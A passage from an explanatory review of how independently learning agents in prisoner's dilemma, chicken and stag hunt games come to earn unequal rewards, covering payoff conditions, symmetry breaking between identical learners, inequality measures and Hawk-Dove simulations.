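# Exploitation and unequal outcomes among independently trained agents in social dilemmas

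## Payoffs, independent learning and measures of unequal reward

Multi-agent reinforcement learning studies computer programs, called agents, that learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent adjusts its behaviour to earn more of a numerical reward. An independent learner learns only from its own reward and treats the other agents as part of the environment. Two independent learners can end up with very different rewards, even if they use the same learning rule and the game offers both the same payoffs. One way this can happen is exploitation, which here means a lasting outcome in which one agent earns more than the other because the other cooperates more.

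These outcomes arise in social dilemmas, games in which each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse if all act selfishly than if all cooperate. Shared fisheries and price wars have this structure. Most of the theory uses a much smaller model with two players, two actions and four payoffs.

### Four payoffs and the games they make

Each player chooses to cooperate (C) or to defect (D). If both cooperate, each earns R, the reward. If both defect, each earns P, the punishment. If only one defects, the defector earns T, the temptation payoff, and the cooperator earns S, the sucker's payoff. In every social dilemma, players earn more from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection, so R is larger than P.

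The games differ in the reason a player has for defecting. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), an early statement of these conditions for reinforcement learners, names two reasons. Greed is the wish to take advantage of a cooperator (T > R), and fear is the wish not to be the only cooperator (P > S). Together they produce the prisoner's dilemma (T > R > P > S), where defecting gives a higher payoff in a single round whatever the other player does. Greed alone produces chicken (T > R > S > P), also known as snowdrift or Hawk-Dove. Fear alone produces the stag hunt (R > T > P > S), where the best reply to a cooperator is to cooperate.

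*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang et al., 2026) uses typical payoffs for chicken. Two drivers who both swerve earn 3 each. If only one swerves, that driver earns 1 and the one who goes straight earns 4. If both go straight, they crash and earn 0 each. In the paper's stag hunt, two players who hunt the stag together earn 4 each. A player who hunts a hare instead earns 3, and a partner left hunting the stag alone earns 0.

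Researchers disagree about which games count as social dilemmas. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) counts a game only if its fully cooperative policies never form an equilibrium, meaning that somebody can always profit at the expense of a committed cooperator. This excludes the stag hunt. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) defines social dilemmas for games with many players and many steps. It requires that each switch from defection to cooperation raise the group's total reward, that every agent gain from defecting in at least one situation, and that all agents prefer universal cooperation to universal defection. This definition includes the stag hunt, but in a two-player matrix game the requirement on total reward becomes 2R > T + S > 2P, which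 excludes some prisoner's dilemmas.

### What "high temptation" can mean

A large T makes defection attractive, but "strong temptation" in a paper may mean any of three conditions, which have different consequences.

A prisoner's dilemma is submodular when a player gains more by defecting against a cooperator than against a defector, that is, when T − R > P − S or, equivalently, T + S > R + P. Fujimoto and Kaneko (2021) use the term in this sense in *Exploitation by asymmetry of information reference in coevolutionary learning in prisoner's dilemma*. The turn-taking condition, T + S > 2R, is stricter. When it holds, two players who alternate between exploiting and being exploited average (T + S)/2 each, more than they would get from constant cooperation. Under the chicken order, S > P, the best reply to a player who will certainly defect is to cooperate.

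The standard prisoner's dilemma matrix is (T, R, P, S) = (5, 3, 1, 0). It is submodular, since T − R is 2 and P − S is 1. It fails the turn-taking condition, since T + S is 5 and 2R is 6, so players who alternate earn 2.5 each on average per round, less than the 3 they would earn from mutual cooperation. It also lacks the chicken order, because a player facing a defector gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting.

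| Payoffs (T, R, P, S) | Submodular: T − R > P − S | Turn-taking: T + S > 2R | Chicken order: S > P |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 3, 1, 0) | yes (2 against 1) | no (5 against 6) | no (0 against 1) |
| (5, 4.5, 1, 0) | no (0.5 against 1) | no (5 against 9) | no (0 against 1) |
| (0, −1, −2, −3) | no (1 against 1) | no (−3 against −2) | no (−3 against −2) |
| (9, 3, 0, −1) | yes (6 against 1) | yes (8 against 6) | no (−1 against 0) |
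| (4, 3, 0, 1) | yes (1 against −1) | no (5 against 6) | yes (1 against 0) |

Any game that meets the turn-taking condition also satisfies the submodular inequality, because 2R is larger than R + P. So does any game of chicken, because T − R is positive and P − S is negative. A game can satisfy the submodular inequality without meeting the turn-taking condition, as the standard matrix shows. Some papers, including *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023), exclude turn-taking games by requiring 2R > T + S in their definition of a social dilemma. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) includes turn-taking games and studies one with payoffs (9, 3, 0, −1).

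The first two rows of the table differ only in R. Fujimoto and Kaneko used this pair in an earlier paper, and lasting exploitation between identical learners appeared with the first matrix and never with the second. Much of the learning literature, however, works on the boundary between the two cases, where T − R equals P − S. The third row, the matrix from *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (the LOLA paper) by Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), is on this boundary. So is the popular donation game, in which a cooperator pays a cost c to give the other player a benefit b, because both differences equal c. Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, treat T − R and P − S as separate parameters of dilemma strength but change both by the same amount, so the game never becomes submodular even as temptation rises.

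### Repeated play and the payoffs of two fixed strategies

In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, neither player has an earlier move to respond to. When the same two players play repeatedly, each can base its next move on earlier rounds. Cooperation can then become worthwhile, because defecting now can change how the other player acts later.

A reactive strategy depends only on the other player's last action, so it can be written as two numbers, the probability of cooperating after the other player cooperated and the probability of cooperating after the other player defected. Tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, is (1, 0), and unconditional defection is (0, 0). A memory-one strategy also depends on the player's own last action, so it needs four probabilities, one for each of the outcomes CC, CD, DC and DD, with the player's own action written first. Every reactive strategy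 is also a memory-one strategy, and tit-for-tat in this notation is (1, 0, 1, 0). Win-stay, lose-shift, also called Pavlov, is (1, 0, 0, 1). It is not reactive, because its response to a defection depends on the player's own last action.

When both players use fixed memory-one strategies, the game becomes a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on the present one. If player X has just cooperated and player Y has just defected, the chance that both cooperate next is X's probability of cooperating after CD multiplied by Y's probability of cooperating after DC. The letters are reversed for Y because each player's own move is listed first. Repeating this calculation for every pair of present and next outcomes gives a four-by-four table of transition probabilities.

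If all the probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, the chain settles into fixed long-run frequencies of the four outcomes, whatever the opening moves. Write these as f(CC), f(CD), f(DC) and f(DD), with X's action first. Mirani and McAvoy (2021), in *Payoff landscapes and the robustness of selfish optimization in iterated games*, give the two average payoffs per round as weighted sums:

X's payoff = f(CC)·R + f(CD)·S + f(DC)·T + f(DD)·P

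Y's payoff = f(CC)·R + f(CD)·T + f(DC)·S + f(DD)·P

Subtracting Y's payoff from X's gives (T − S) × (f(DC) − f(CD)), where the second factor is Y's overall cooperation rate minus X's. So in a symmetric two-player game, a lasting payoff gap always means that the player who earns less cooperates more often.

When strategies use only probabilities of 0 and 1, the opening moves can affect payoffs indefinitely. Two tit-for-tat players who both start with C earn R in every round. If only one starts with D, they take turns defecting indefinitely and each average (T + S)/2.

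*Emergence of Exploitation as Symmetry Breaking in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Fujimoto and Kaneko, 2019) derives a short closed form for the frequencies for reactive strategies. Suppose a grudging player X cooperates half the time after the other's cooperation and never after a defection, (0.5, 0), while a generous player Y always cooperates after cooperation and half the time after a defection, (1, 0.5). In the long run, X cooperates in one round out of three and Y in two out of three. With the standard matrix, X averages 3.11 per round, slightly above the payoff for mutual cooperation, and Y averages 1.44.

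### The naive learner and its moving target

Strategies in learning research do not stay fixed. The usual starting point is the naive learner, an independent learner that improves its policy as if the other agent's policy were going to stay as it is. Foerster and colleagues describe it first in an idealised form: at every step the agent jumps to the policy that earns most against the other's current policy. Real learners cannot search all policies, so they take small steps uphill. If θ stands for the numbers that define agent 1's policy, φ for those of agent 2, and V for agent 1's expected discounted reward (later rounds count for a little less), the update is

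new θ = θ + δ × (gradient of V(θ, φ) with respect to θ)

where δ is the step size. The gradient records how much V would rise if agent 1 nudged each of its probabilities while φ stayed put. Agent 2 makes the same calculation with the roles reversed. Neither formula contains a term for how the other agent will respond to the change, and such terms are what opponent shaping adds.

But φ does not stay fixed. In the example of the grudging X and the generous Y, Y earns more the more it cooperates, and full cooperation earns it 1.5, the most any strategy can earn against this X. By moving to full cooperation, Y gains only 0.06 but raises X's payoff from 3.11 to 4. X now faces an unconditional cooperator, against which it can earn 5 by always defecting. Once X does so, Y earns 0 by cooperating and would earn 1 by defecting. Each player's sensible improvement removes the conditions that made the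 other's policy sensible. Learning theorists call such an environment non-stationary. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) point out in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* that this breaks standard reinforcement learning's assumption that the environment's rules stay fixed while the agent learns them.

Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, show when the direction of improvement reverses for reactive strategies in the donation game. They measure a player's reciprocity, r, as how much more likely the player is to cooperate after cooperation than after defection. One additional unit of cooperation lowers the learner's payoff by c and raises it by r × b through the co-player's response. Both of the learner's cooperation probabilities therefore rise when the co-player's r exceeds c/b and fall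 when it is lower. If c/b is 0.5, the learner becomes more cooperative against a co-player with reciprocity 0.6. If the co-player's own learning then lowers its reciprocity to 0.4, the learner starts to become less cooperative.

### Where two naive learners usually end up

Independent learners commonly end in mutual defection, a symmetric outcome. The LOLA paper (2018) gave an early report of this for agents with exact gradients. Over 50 training runs from random starting policies, pairs of naive learners finished with an average reward of −1.98 per round, where constant mutual defection gives −2 and constant mutual cooperation gives −1. McAvoy and colleagues found much the same with a cruder learner, which tries small random changes to a memory-one strategy and keeps those that raise its own payoff. In 100,000 runs of the donation game with a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, the great majority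 ended in mutual defection, about 6 per cent reached mutual cooperation, and a smaller share ended in alternation.

Both of these experiments use payoffs on the boundary of the submodular condition, so they are weak evidence about how often exploitation occurs inside it. The (9, 3, 0, −1) game is well inside, and McAvoy and colleagues report that two selfish learners typically fail to cooperate at all there too, although taking turns would give each of them a payoff of 4. With payoffs of (5, 3, 1, 0), Fujimoto and Kaneko's simulations of memory-one learners end in mutual cooperation, mutual defection, alternation or exploitation, depending on the initial strategies.

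Even purely selfish learners can learn to cooperate. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that an agent using Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, can move from constant defection to the cooperative Pavlov strategy when it learns against a copy of itself. Wolfe and Plotkin's simulated population of 2,500 gradient learners collapsed into defection when all the agents had the same learning rate, but moved to generous tit-for-tat, which returns cooperation and forgives some defections, when their rates varied widely.

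Chicken, also called the snowdrift game, is the clear exception to symmetry. Two selfish learners in McAvoy and colleagues' version often end up with one cooperating every round and the other defecting every round, and the starting strategies and chance decide which gets which role. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, this unequal result needs no special explanation, because each agent is already giving its best reply to the other.

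### Measuring the inequality

The simplest measure is the payoff gap, the difference between the two agents' average rewards per round. McAvoy and colleagues use its negative as a fairness score, which one of their learning rules is designed to increase. The gap is easy to read, but it depends on the units, so multiplying every payoff by ten also multiplies the gap by ten.

Inequality can also be measured by subtracting the mutual defection payoff, P, from each agent's average reward and dividing the larger gain by the smaller. If X earns 4 and Y earns 1.5 in the standard game, their gains are 3 and 0.5, and the ratio is 6. Rescaling the payoffs or adding a constant to them does not change this ratio, which is also the quantity that an extortionate strategy holds fixed. Its weakness is that it grows without limit as the poorer agent's reward approaches P and loses its meaning below P.

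Comparing each payoff with R and P gives information that neither the gap nor the ratio contains. An exploiter that earns more than R has done better than it would have under mutual cooperation. One that earns less than R has outscored its opponent but done worse than under mutual cooperation. Lee and colleagues note, for instance, that winning by 2.10 to 1.30 is worth less than mutual cooperation at 3 each. The benchmark for the poorer agent is P. In a prisoner's dilemma, constant defection guarantees at least P, so an agent stuck below P could always do better by changing its policy. An agent above P may or may not be able to improve. In chicken, for example, a driver who always swerves for one who always goes straight earns 1, and would earn 0 by going straight too.

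Mirani and McAvoy apply a related comparison to strategies. They hold one player's strategy fixed, find the opponent's most profitable reply, and compare the two players' payoffs. The fixed strategy is "exploiting" if its user earns more, "exploitable" if the opponent does, and "fair" if they earn the same. The grudging X is exploiting by this test, because Y can earn at most 1.5 against it, and X earns 4 if Y reaches that payoff by cooperating throughout.

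For groups, researchers usually measure unequal reward with the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality. Perolat and colleagues define equality as one minus this coefficient, which is the sum of the absolute differences in reward between all ordered pairs of agents, divided by 2N times the group's total reward, where N is the number of agents. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) reports the same coefficient for networks of learners. An equality score of 1 means identical rewards. If one agent takes everything, the score is 1/N, which is 0.5 for a pair and about 0.08 for a group of twelve, so scores from groups of different sizes can't be compared directly. Adding a constant to every payoff also changes the score. Rewards of 4 and 1.5 give an equality of 0.77, but with 10 added to every payoff, the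 same behaviour scores 0.95. With negative payoffs like those in the LOLA matrix, the score can exceed 1. Equality also ignores how much there is to share, so agents that all defect are perfectly equal. For this reason, Perolat and colleagues also report efficiency, the group's total reward.

None of these numbers reveals why one agent has more. Some games are asymmetric: *Fairness over Equality* (2026), for instance, studies dilemmas in which each agent has its own T, R, P and S. Two pairs of agents can then have identical scores for different reasons:

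- Both agents cooperate in every round, but one has richer ground to harvest: rewards of 4 and 1.5, inequality without exploitation.
- Both agents play (5, 3, 1, 0), one cooperating in every round and the other in half of them: rewards of 4 and 1.5, inequality through exploitation if the pattern lasts.

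## View one: identical learners can settle into unequal roles

An agent can exploit another without being more capable. According to the first view, two agents with the same payoffs and the same learning rule can become exploiter and exploited because they start with slightly different strategies. Learning enlarges the difference until each agent's behaviour is worthwhile given the other's. Physicists call it symmetry breaking when a symmetric system settles into an asymmetric state in this way.

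Fujimoto and Kaneko made the main case for this view in 2019. Researchers already knew that a player who commits to an extortionate strategy can exploit one who adapts to it. Fujimoto and Kaneko found that exploitation can also last when both players keep adapting, in a submodular prisoner's dilemma, where T − R exceeds P − S.

### Cooperation rates as a crossing point

The players in the model use reactive strategies. Write x(C) for the probability that player X cooperates after Y has cooperated, and x(D) for the probability that X cooperates after Y has defected. X's reciprocity, r(X), is the difference between the two. If Y cooperates in a share y of all rounds, X's own cooperation rate, x, follows directly, and the same reasoning gives Y's rate:

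x = x(D) + r(X)·y

y = y(D) + r(Y)·x

Fujimoto and Kaneko call these the players' response functions. On a graph with x on one axis and y on the other, each is a straight line, and the long-run cooperation rates are at the point where the two lines cross. Solving the pair gives

x = [x(D) + r(X)·y(D)] / [1 − r(X)·r(Y)]

and the same formula with the letters exchanged gives y. For the grudging X and the generous Y described earlier, the lines are x = 0.5y and y = 0.5 + 0.5x, which cross at x = 1/3 and y = 2/3.

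In the long run, the two players' moves within a round are statistically independent, so both cooperate with probability xy, X alone defects with probability (1 − x)y, and so on. The two cooperation rates therefore determine both payoffs. But many pairs of strategies share a crossing point, and the slopes of their lines determine whether the players stay there.

### Where learning stops

Both players are naive learners. The model assumes that strategies change much more slowly than rounds go by, so each player can measure exactly how an action affects its long-run payoff against the other's current strategy. Let A stand for X's total advantage, now and in later rounds, from cooperating once instead of defecting. X's two probabilities then change at these rates:

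change in x(C) = x(C)·(1 − x(C))·y·A

change in x(D) = x(D)·(1 − x(D))·(1 − y)·A

Both probabilities rise when A is positive and fall when it is negative. The other factors affect only how fast they change. For example, X uses x(C) only after Y has cooperated, so x(C) changes faster when Y cooperates often. Learning also slows as a probability approaches 0 or 1, because X then rarely tries the alternative.

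The advantage itself depends on a cost and a benefit:

A = [r(Y)·B − K] / [1 − r(X)·r(Y)]

K = y(T − R) + (1 − y)(P − S)

B = x(R − S) + (1 − x)(T − P)

K is what X gives up in the current round by cooperating. B is how much more X earns in a round when Y cooperates than when Y defects. Y's reciprocity, r(Y), measures how much X's cooperation raises the chance that Y cooperates next. The denominator accounts for the effects in later rounds, as each response prompts another. X benefits from cooperating when r(Y) is larger than K/B, and the same condition applies to Y with X and Y swapped.

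The players can come to rest in three ways:

- In mutual defection, both players always defect. With the standard payoffs (5, 3, 1, 0), this is stable if neither player would answer a stray act of cooperation with cooperation more than a quarter of the time.
- In mutual cooperation, both players always cooperate. With the same payoffs, this is stable if neither would forgive a defection more than a third of the time.
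- At an intermediate point, both players cooperate some of the time, and A is zero for each of them. This requires r(Y) to equal K/B, and r(X) to equal the corresponding ratio for Y.

Fujimoto and Kaneko prove that there are no other stable resting points. For instance, a constant cooperator cannot stay matched with a constant defector, because the cooperator would learn to defect. Lasting exploitation is therefore possible only at intermediate points. There are many of these, because the two conditions on r(X) and r(Y) leave two of the four probabilities free. Each combination of x and y corresponds to exactly one pair of strategies, provided that all four probabilities are between 0 and 1.

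### One exploitative resting point in numbers

Suppose that X cooperates in 35 per cent of rounds and Y in 65 per cent, with the standard payoffs. Cooperating lowers X's payoff in the current round by an average of 0.65 × 2 + 0.35 × 1 = 1.65. Y's cooperation raises X's payoff by an average of 0.35 × 3 + 0.65 × 4 = 3.65. X therefore does equally well by cooperating or defecting if Y's reciprocity is 1.65/3.65, or 0.452. For Y, the loss from cooperating is 1.35 and the gain from X's cooperation is 3.35, so Y does equally well either way if X's reciprocity is 0.403.

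These numbers determine the strategies. X cooperates after a defection with probability 0.35 − 0.65 × 0.403 = 0.088, and after cooperation with probability 0.088 + 0.403 = 0.491. For Y, the same calculation gives 0.492 after a defection and 0.944 after cooperation.

| | Exploiter X | Exploited Y |
|---|---|---|
| Overall cooperation rate | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Strategy (after cooperation, after defection) | (0.491, 0.088) | (0.944, 0.492) |
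| Average payoff per round | 3.02 | 1.52 |
| Payoff from always defecting instead | 2.97 | 1.35 |
| Payoff from always cooperating instead | 2.83 | 1.47 |

X earns slightly more than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation. Y earns about half as much as X, but still more than the 1 it would get from mutual defection. The last two rows, which hold the other player's strategy fixed, show why neither player changes its own. If Y stopped cooperating, X would cooperate in only about 9 per cent of rounds, and Y's payoff would fall from 1.52 to 1.35. No other reactive strategy would earn Y more than 1.52 against this X.

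Both players punish defection, but unequally. X rarely cooperates after Y defects, and does so only half the time after Y cooperates. Y nearly always cooperates after X cooperates, and about half the time after X defects. X's small rewards still make cooperation worthwhile for Y, and Y's mild punishments keep X from always defecting.

At the most unequal stable point for this matrix, the exploiter plays (0.375, 0), cooperates 1/4 of the time and gets a payoff of 3.25. The exploited player plays (1, 0.556), cooperates 2/3 of the time and gets 1.17. The exploiter's gain over the mutual defection payoff is 13.5 times the exploited player's, compared with about 4 times at the point in the table.

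### Why greed must outweigh fear

Intermediate resting points exist in every prisoner's dilemma, but only some of them are stable. The difference lies in the sizes of greed (T − R) and fear (P − S). Let G be the first minus the second. X's average payoff can then be written as

X's payoff = P − (P − S)·x + (T − P)·y − G·xy

When X changes its cooperation rate, Y's rate changes too, along the line y = y(D) + r(Y)·x. Substituting this line into the payoff formula gives a curve in x with the squared term −G·r(Y)·x². Y's reciprocity, r(Y), is positive at every intermediate resting point because K and B are both positive, so the sign of G determines the curve's shape. X is at the top of a hill if G is positive and at the bottom of a valley if G is negative. In the valley, a small step in either direction raises X's payoff and encourages a further step the same way.

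The matrix (5, 4.5, 1, 0), where G is −0.5, is an example of the valley. This game also has a resting point at cooperation rates of 0.35 and 0.65, but with different strategies. X earns 3.364 there. Against the same Y, it would earn 3.374 by always defecting and 3.398 by always cooperating. The slope at the resting point is zero, so a learner exactly there would stay, but any disturbance would move it away.

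When G is positive, neither player can raise its own payoff with a small change to its strategy, but each player's changes also alter which strategy is best for the other. Fujimoto and Kaneko therefore calculated eigenvalues, which give the rates at which small disturbances grow or shrink. They found no stable intermediate points when G is zero or negative, and a region of them when G is positive. At the point in the table, two of the four eigenvalues are about −0.15 ± 0.54i. The negative real part means that a disturbance dies away, and the imaginary part means that it oscillates as it does so, shrinking to about a fifth of its size with each full cycle. The other two eigenvalues are zero, so some disturbances neither grow nor shrink.

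The same condition makes sense from each player's side. The exploiter usually faces a cooperator, so its expected gain from defecting is mostly T − R, while the exploited player usually faces a defector, so its expected loss from cooperating is mostly P − S. When T − R is larger, the exploiter has more reason to defect than the exploited player. In the example, cooperating in a given round lowers the exploiter's expected payoff by 1.65 and the exploited player's by 1.35.

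### Four paths from the starting strategies

An exploitative resting point matters only if learners reach it. Fujimoto and Kaneko followed pairs of learners in a game with payoffs (5, 3.25, 1, 0). In all four runs, player 1 started close to tit-for-tat, with the strategy (0.9, 0.1), and player 2 started with a 0.9 probability of cooperating after cooperation. Player 2's initial probability of cooperating after defection varied between runs.

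| Player 2's initial forgiveness | Path | Final outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Both become more cooperative together | Mutual cooperation |
| 0.25 | Player 2 becomes too forgiving, and player 1 starts to defect | Player 1 exploits player 2 |
| 0.65 | Player 1 exploits player 2, who then punishes more, and later both punish | Mutual cooperation |
| 0.70 | Player 1 exploits player 2, whose punishment then overshoots | Player 2 exploits player 1 |

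The second run shows how a small difference grows. At first, both players move towards cooperation. Player 2, who is more forgiving, ends up cooperating almost regardless of what player 1 does, and player 1 learns to exploit this. Player 2 does not punish player 1 more in response, because cooperating still gives it a higher payoff than the alternatives.

In the third and fourth runs, the early exploitation is too severe to last. Player 2 learns to punish it and becomes less forgiving. When player 2's forgiveness starts at 0.65, player 1 also begins to punish, and the two recover full cooperation. When it starts at 0.70, the punishment is so one-sided that player 1 learns to cooperate almost unconditionally, and the roles reverse. With larger initial differences, the oscillation lasts longer, and which player wins follows a complicated pattern.

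This makes it hard to explain a particular case of exploitation by looking at the two agents. The eventual exploiter may have started as the more forgiving player, and changing one probability by 0.05 can turn equal payoffs into very unequal ones. The payoff gap jumps from zero to a substantial value at the boundary between starting strategies that lead to cooperation and those that lead to exploitation.

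Fujimoto and Kaneko found that letting one player learn up to thirty times faster than the other did not change the set of stable exploitative points, although it could change how the players approached them.

### Raising the reward for cooperation

With T = 5, P = 1 and S = 0, the game is submodular when R is below 4. Fujimoto and Kaneko varied R from 2.5, the lowest value at which constant cooperation gives players at least as much as taking turns defecting, up to 5. At 2.5, almost no starting strategies in their maps led to mutual cooperation, and even a tiny initial difference between the players led to some exploitation. As R rose, more starting strategies led to cooperation and fewer to exploitation. Above 4, every exploitative point was unstable.

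Their formula for the most unequal stable point adds a less obvious result. The cooperation rates there are (P − S)/[(R − S) + (P − S)] for the exploiter and (T − P)/[(T − R) + (T − P)] for the exploited player, which give the following values:

| R | Cooperation rates | Payoffs | Payoff gap | Exploiter's payoff minus R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.29 and 0.62 | 2.91 and 1.26 | 1.65 | 0.41 |
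| 3.0 | 0.25 and 0.67 | 3.25 and 1.17 | 2.08 | 0.25 |
| 3.5 | 0.22 and 0.73 | 3.61 and 1.08 | 2.53 | 0.11 |
| 3.9 | 0.20 and 0.78 | 3.92 and 1.02 | 2.90 | 0.02 |

A higher reward for cooperation makes exploitation less common but allows it to be more unequal. It also shrinks the exploiter's advantage over mutual cooperation. Just below the threshold, the exploiter at the most unequal point earns about as much as it would under mutual cooperation, while the exploited player earns about as much as it would under mutual defection.

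### A longer memory can be a disadvantage

In their 2021 sequel, Fujimoto and Kaneko gave some players memory-one strategies, which let them also respond to their own last action. The extra information helps against an opponent that never changes. In simulations against the fixed strategy (0.9, 0.1), memory-one learners improved more slowly than reactive learners but ended with a higher average payoff.

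When both sides learned, the advantage reversed. Fujimoto and Kaneko matched a memory-one learner with a reactive learner from 10,000 random starting points, using the standard payoffs. Some pairs ended in mutual cooperation or defection, but whenever one learner exploited the other, the reactive learner was the exploiter. Between two memory-one learners, exploitation was equally common in both directions.

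The example with payoffs of 3.02 and 1.52 helps explain this. Suppose the exploited player, Y, can now remember its own moves, while X keeps the strategy (0.491, 0.088). Y then does best by alternating between cooperation and defection. Each time Y cooperates, X becomes more likely to cooperate in the next round, and Y takes advantage by defecting. This raises Y's payoff from 1.52 to 1.61, so its earlier strategy, although the best reply among reactive strategies, was not the best among memory-one strategies.

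However, if Y simply alternates, it no longer responds to what X does, so X has no reason to cooperate. By always defecting, X would raise its own payoff to 3 and reduce Y's to 0.5. Alternating looked like a sensible improvement for Y when X's strategy was fixed, but it makes Y easier to exploit once X can adapt.

If the exploiter, X, gains the same memory while Y's strategy stays fixed, X also learns to alternate. X's payoff rises by only 0.10, to 3.13, while Y's rises by 0.51, to 2.04. Fujimoto and Kaneko found that, across the exploitative points, a memory-one player's improvement benefits its reactive opponent more than itself.

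When both players keep learning, their strategies follow a permanent cycle in which mutual cooperation never occurs. The exploited player always defects after cooperating with a defector and always cooperates after defecting on a cooperator. Its probability of cooperating after mutual defection rises and falls over the cycle. The exploiter never cooperates after the other player defects, and its probability of cooperating after defecting on a cooperator also rises and falls. The equations resemble those for predators and prey, because the exploiter defects more as the exploited player becomes more cooperative.

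The exploitation goes only one way because a reactive player can take the exploiter's role in this cycle but not the exploited one. The exploiter responds to a defection in the same way whatever its own last move was, while the exploited player's response depends on its own last move.

The payoffs are also worse than in the reactive game. At the centre of the cycles, the exploiter earns (T + S)/2 and the exploited player earns P, or 2.5 and 1 with the standard matrix. The exploited player does no better than it would by always defecting. The exploitation lasts even though the exploiter earns less than it would under mutual cooperation.

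Fujimoto and Kaneko also tested two intermediate types of player, one that remembers its own last move only if the other player cooperated and one that remembers it only if the other player defected. Among the resulting four types, whenever exploitation emerged between players with different amounts of information, the simpler player exploited the more complex one. They then compared all fifteen ways of grouping the outcomes of the last round and found only one exception to this pattern. They also found that exploitation disappeared among the four main types when the payoffs were not submodular.

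### Hawks and doves in groups of ten

Unequal roles emerge more easily in chicken, which biologists usually call Hawk-Dove. *Learning, exploitation and bias in games* (McNamara, Houston and Leimar, 2021) simulates the game with 15,000 individuals divided into groups of ten. In each contest, two members of a group compete for a resource worth V = 2. A hawk takes it from a dove, and two doves have an equal chance of getting it. When two hawks fight, the winner takes the resource and the loser's payoff is −C, where C = 4. The average payoffs are T = 2, R = 1, S = 0 and P = −1.

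All the individuals used the same learning rule. Each estimated its average reward from playing hawk and from playing dove, usually chose the action with the higher estimate, and occasionally tried the other. They did not recognise one another, so they could not reward or punish a particular opponent.

In almost every group, about half of all choices were hawk. Most individuals settled on one action and played it most of the time, rather than mixing the two equally. Roughly half became hawks and half became doves, and the hawks earned more.

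The payoffs explain why the doves did not switch. In a group with five hawks and five doves, a hawk faces four other hawks and five doves, so it earns an average of (4 × −1 + 5 × 2)/9 = 0.67 per contest. A dove faces five hawks and four other doves, and earns (5 × 0 + 4 × 1)/9 = 0.44. If a dove became a hawk, it would still face five hawks and four doves, and would earn only 0.33. If a hawk became a dove, it would earn 0.56. Each individual is therefore playing its best reply to the others, although those that happened to become hawks earn more.

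With an equal split, the gap between the two roles is 2/(N − 1) in a group of N, and it arises only because individuals do not play against themselves. It is 0.22 in a group of ten and 0.04 in a group of fifty. McNamara and colleagues found similar results in a game where animals forage alone or share a common resource, and in another where they search for food or take what others have found. In both games, the more selfish role had the higher payoff, and the advantage shrank in larger groups.

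When roles are unequal, an individual can benefit by pushing others into the worse one. McNamara and colleagues tested this by making one individual perceive the resource as more valuable than it was. It played hawk more often, so the others earned less from playing hawk and learned to play dove more often. The individual that overvalued the resource earned more than those that valued it accurately, even though it often chose an action that was worse for it in the short run. Overvaluing the resource was a simple form of opponent shaping that did not require the individual to know anything about how the others learned.

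McNamara and colleagues then let the distortion evolve over 10,000 generations, with higher earners producing more offspring. In small groups, the population came to overvalue the resource substantially, while in groups of fifty the bias was close to zero. Once most individuals overvalued the resource, hawks lost their advantage over doves, and most individuals would have earned slightly more per contest as doves. Average payoffs in the population also fell, because there was more fighting. In this setting, accurate learners are easy to exploit, and overvaluing the resource protects against that, but everyone is worse off when all of them do it.

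The split into roles also depends on how much past experience each learner uses. *Stable mixing in hawk dove games* studies two populations whose members play each other. Earlier models had predicted that one population would become hawks and the other doves from almost any starting point. But when agents revise their behaviour using payoffs from only a few past interactions, both populations can settle into a stable mixture of the two actions. McNamara and colleagues' learners average over all their past contests, which makes a division of roles easier to maintain.

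### Noise could move the players between resting points

The prisoner's dilemma results depend on exact learning. Fujimoto and Kaneko's players know precisely how changing their strategy would affect their long-run payoffs, whereas most reinforcement learners estimate this from a limited number of noisy rounds.

Noise could matter because the exploitative points form a continuous surface. Learning returns the players to the surface if a disturbance pushes them off it, though not necessarily to the same point, and it does not correct movement along the surface, which is why two eigenvalues are zero. Repeated small errors could therefore move a pair from severe exploitation to mild exploitation, equal payoffs or even reversed roles. They could also move a pair toward the most unequal point, where the exploiter never forgives a defection and the exploited player always rewards cooperation. Learning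 is slow near that point, so the pair might stay there for a long time. The exact model does not determine which outcome would occur. Exploitation is "stable" here only in the sense that it survives small disturbances, and a particular payoff gap may not.

### Many experiments use payoffs on the boundary

The choice of payoffs is a separate problem when looking for this effect. In the donation game, T − R and P − S both equal the cost c, so G is zero. K then equals c and B equals the benefit b, whatever the players' cooperation rates. This makes X's payoff along Y's response function a straight line, with no peak where X could settle.

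The model therefore predicts no stable exploitation in any donation game, however large the benefit b. Raising b increases the payoff from defecting on a cooperator, but it never makes greed larger than fear, so the absence of lasting exploitation between selfish learners in these games is not evidence against the view.

*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) also uses payoffs on the boundary, in a game where two players choose whether to invest in a shared pool that grows and is then split equally. Investing costs a player the same amount whatever the other player does. In 1,000 simulated runs for each growth rate, Q-learners mostly defected when growth was low. When growth was high, they cooperated imperfectly and switched between cooperation and defection. The learners had no memory of earlier rounds, so they could not have used the unequal punishments that support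 exploitation in Fujimoto and Kaneko's model.

### What Q-learning studies have found

A closer test would train two agents separately in a submodular game and allow them to cooperate with intermediate probabilities. Standard Q-learning makes such probabilities difficult to learn. Apart from occasional random exploration, a Q-learner picks the action with the highest estimated value, so its learned strategy consists mostly of probabilities near 0 or 1. With the standard payoffs, the reciprocity at an intermediate resting point lies between 1/4 and 2/3, whereas a reactive strategy with no randomness has a reciprocity of −1, 0 or 1.

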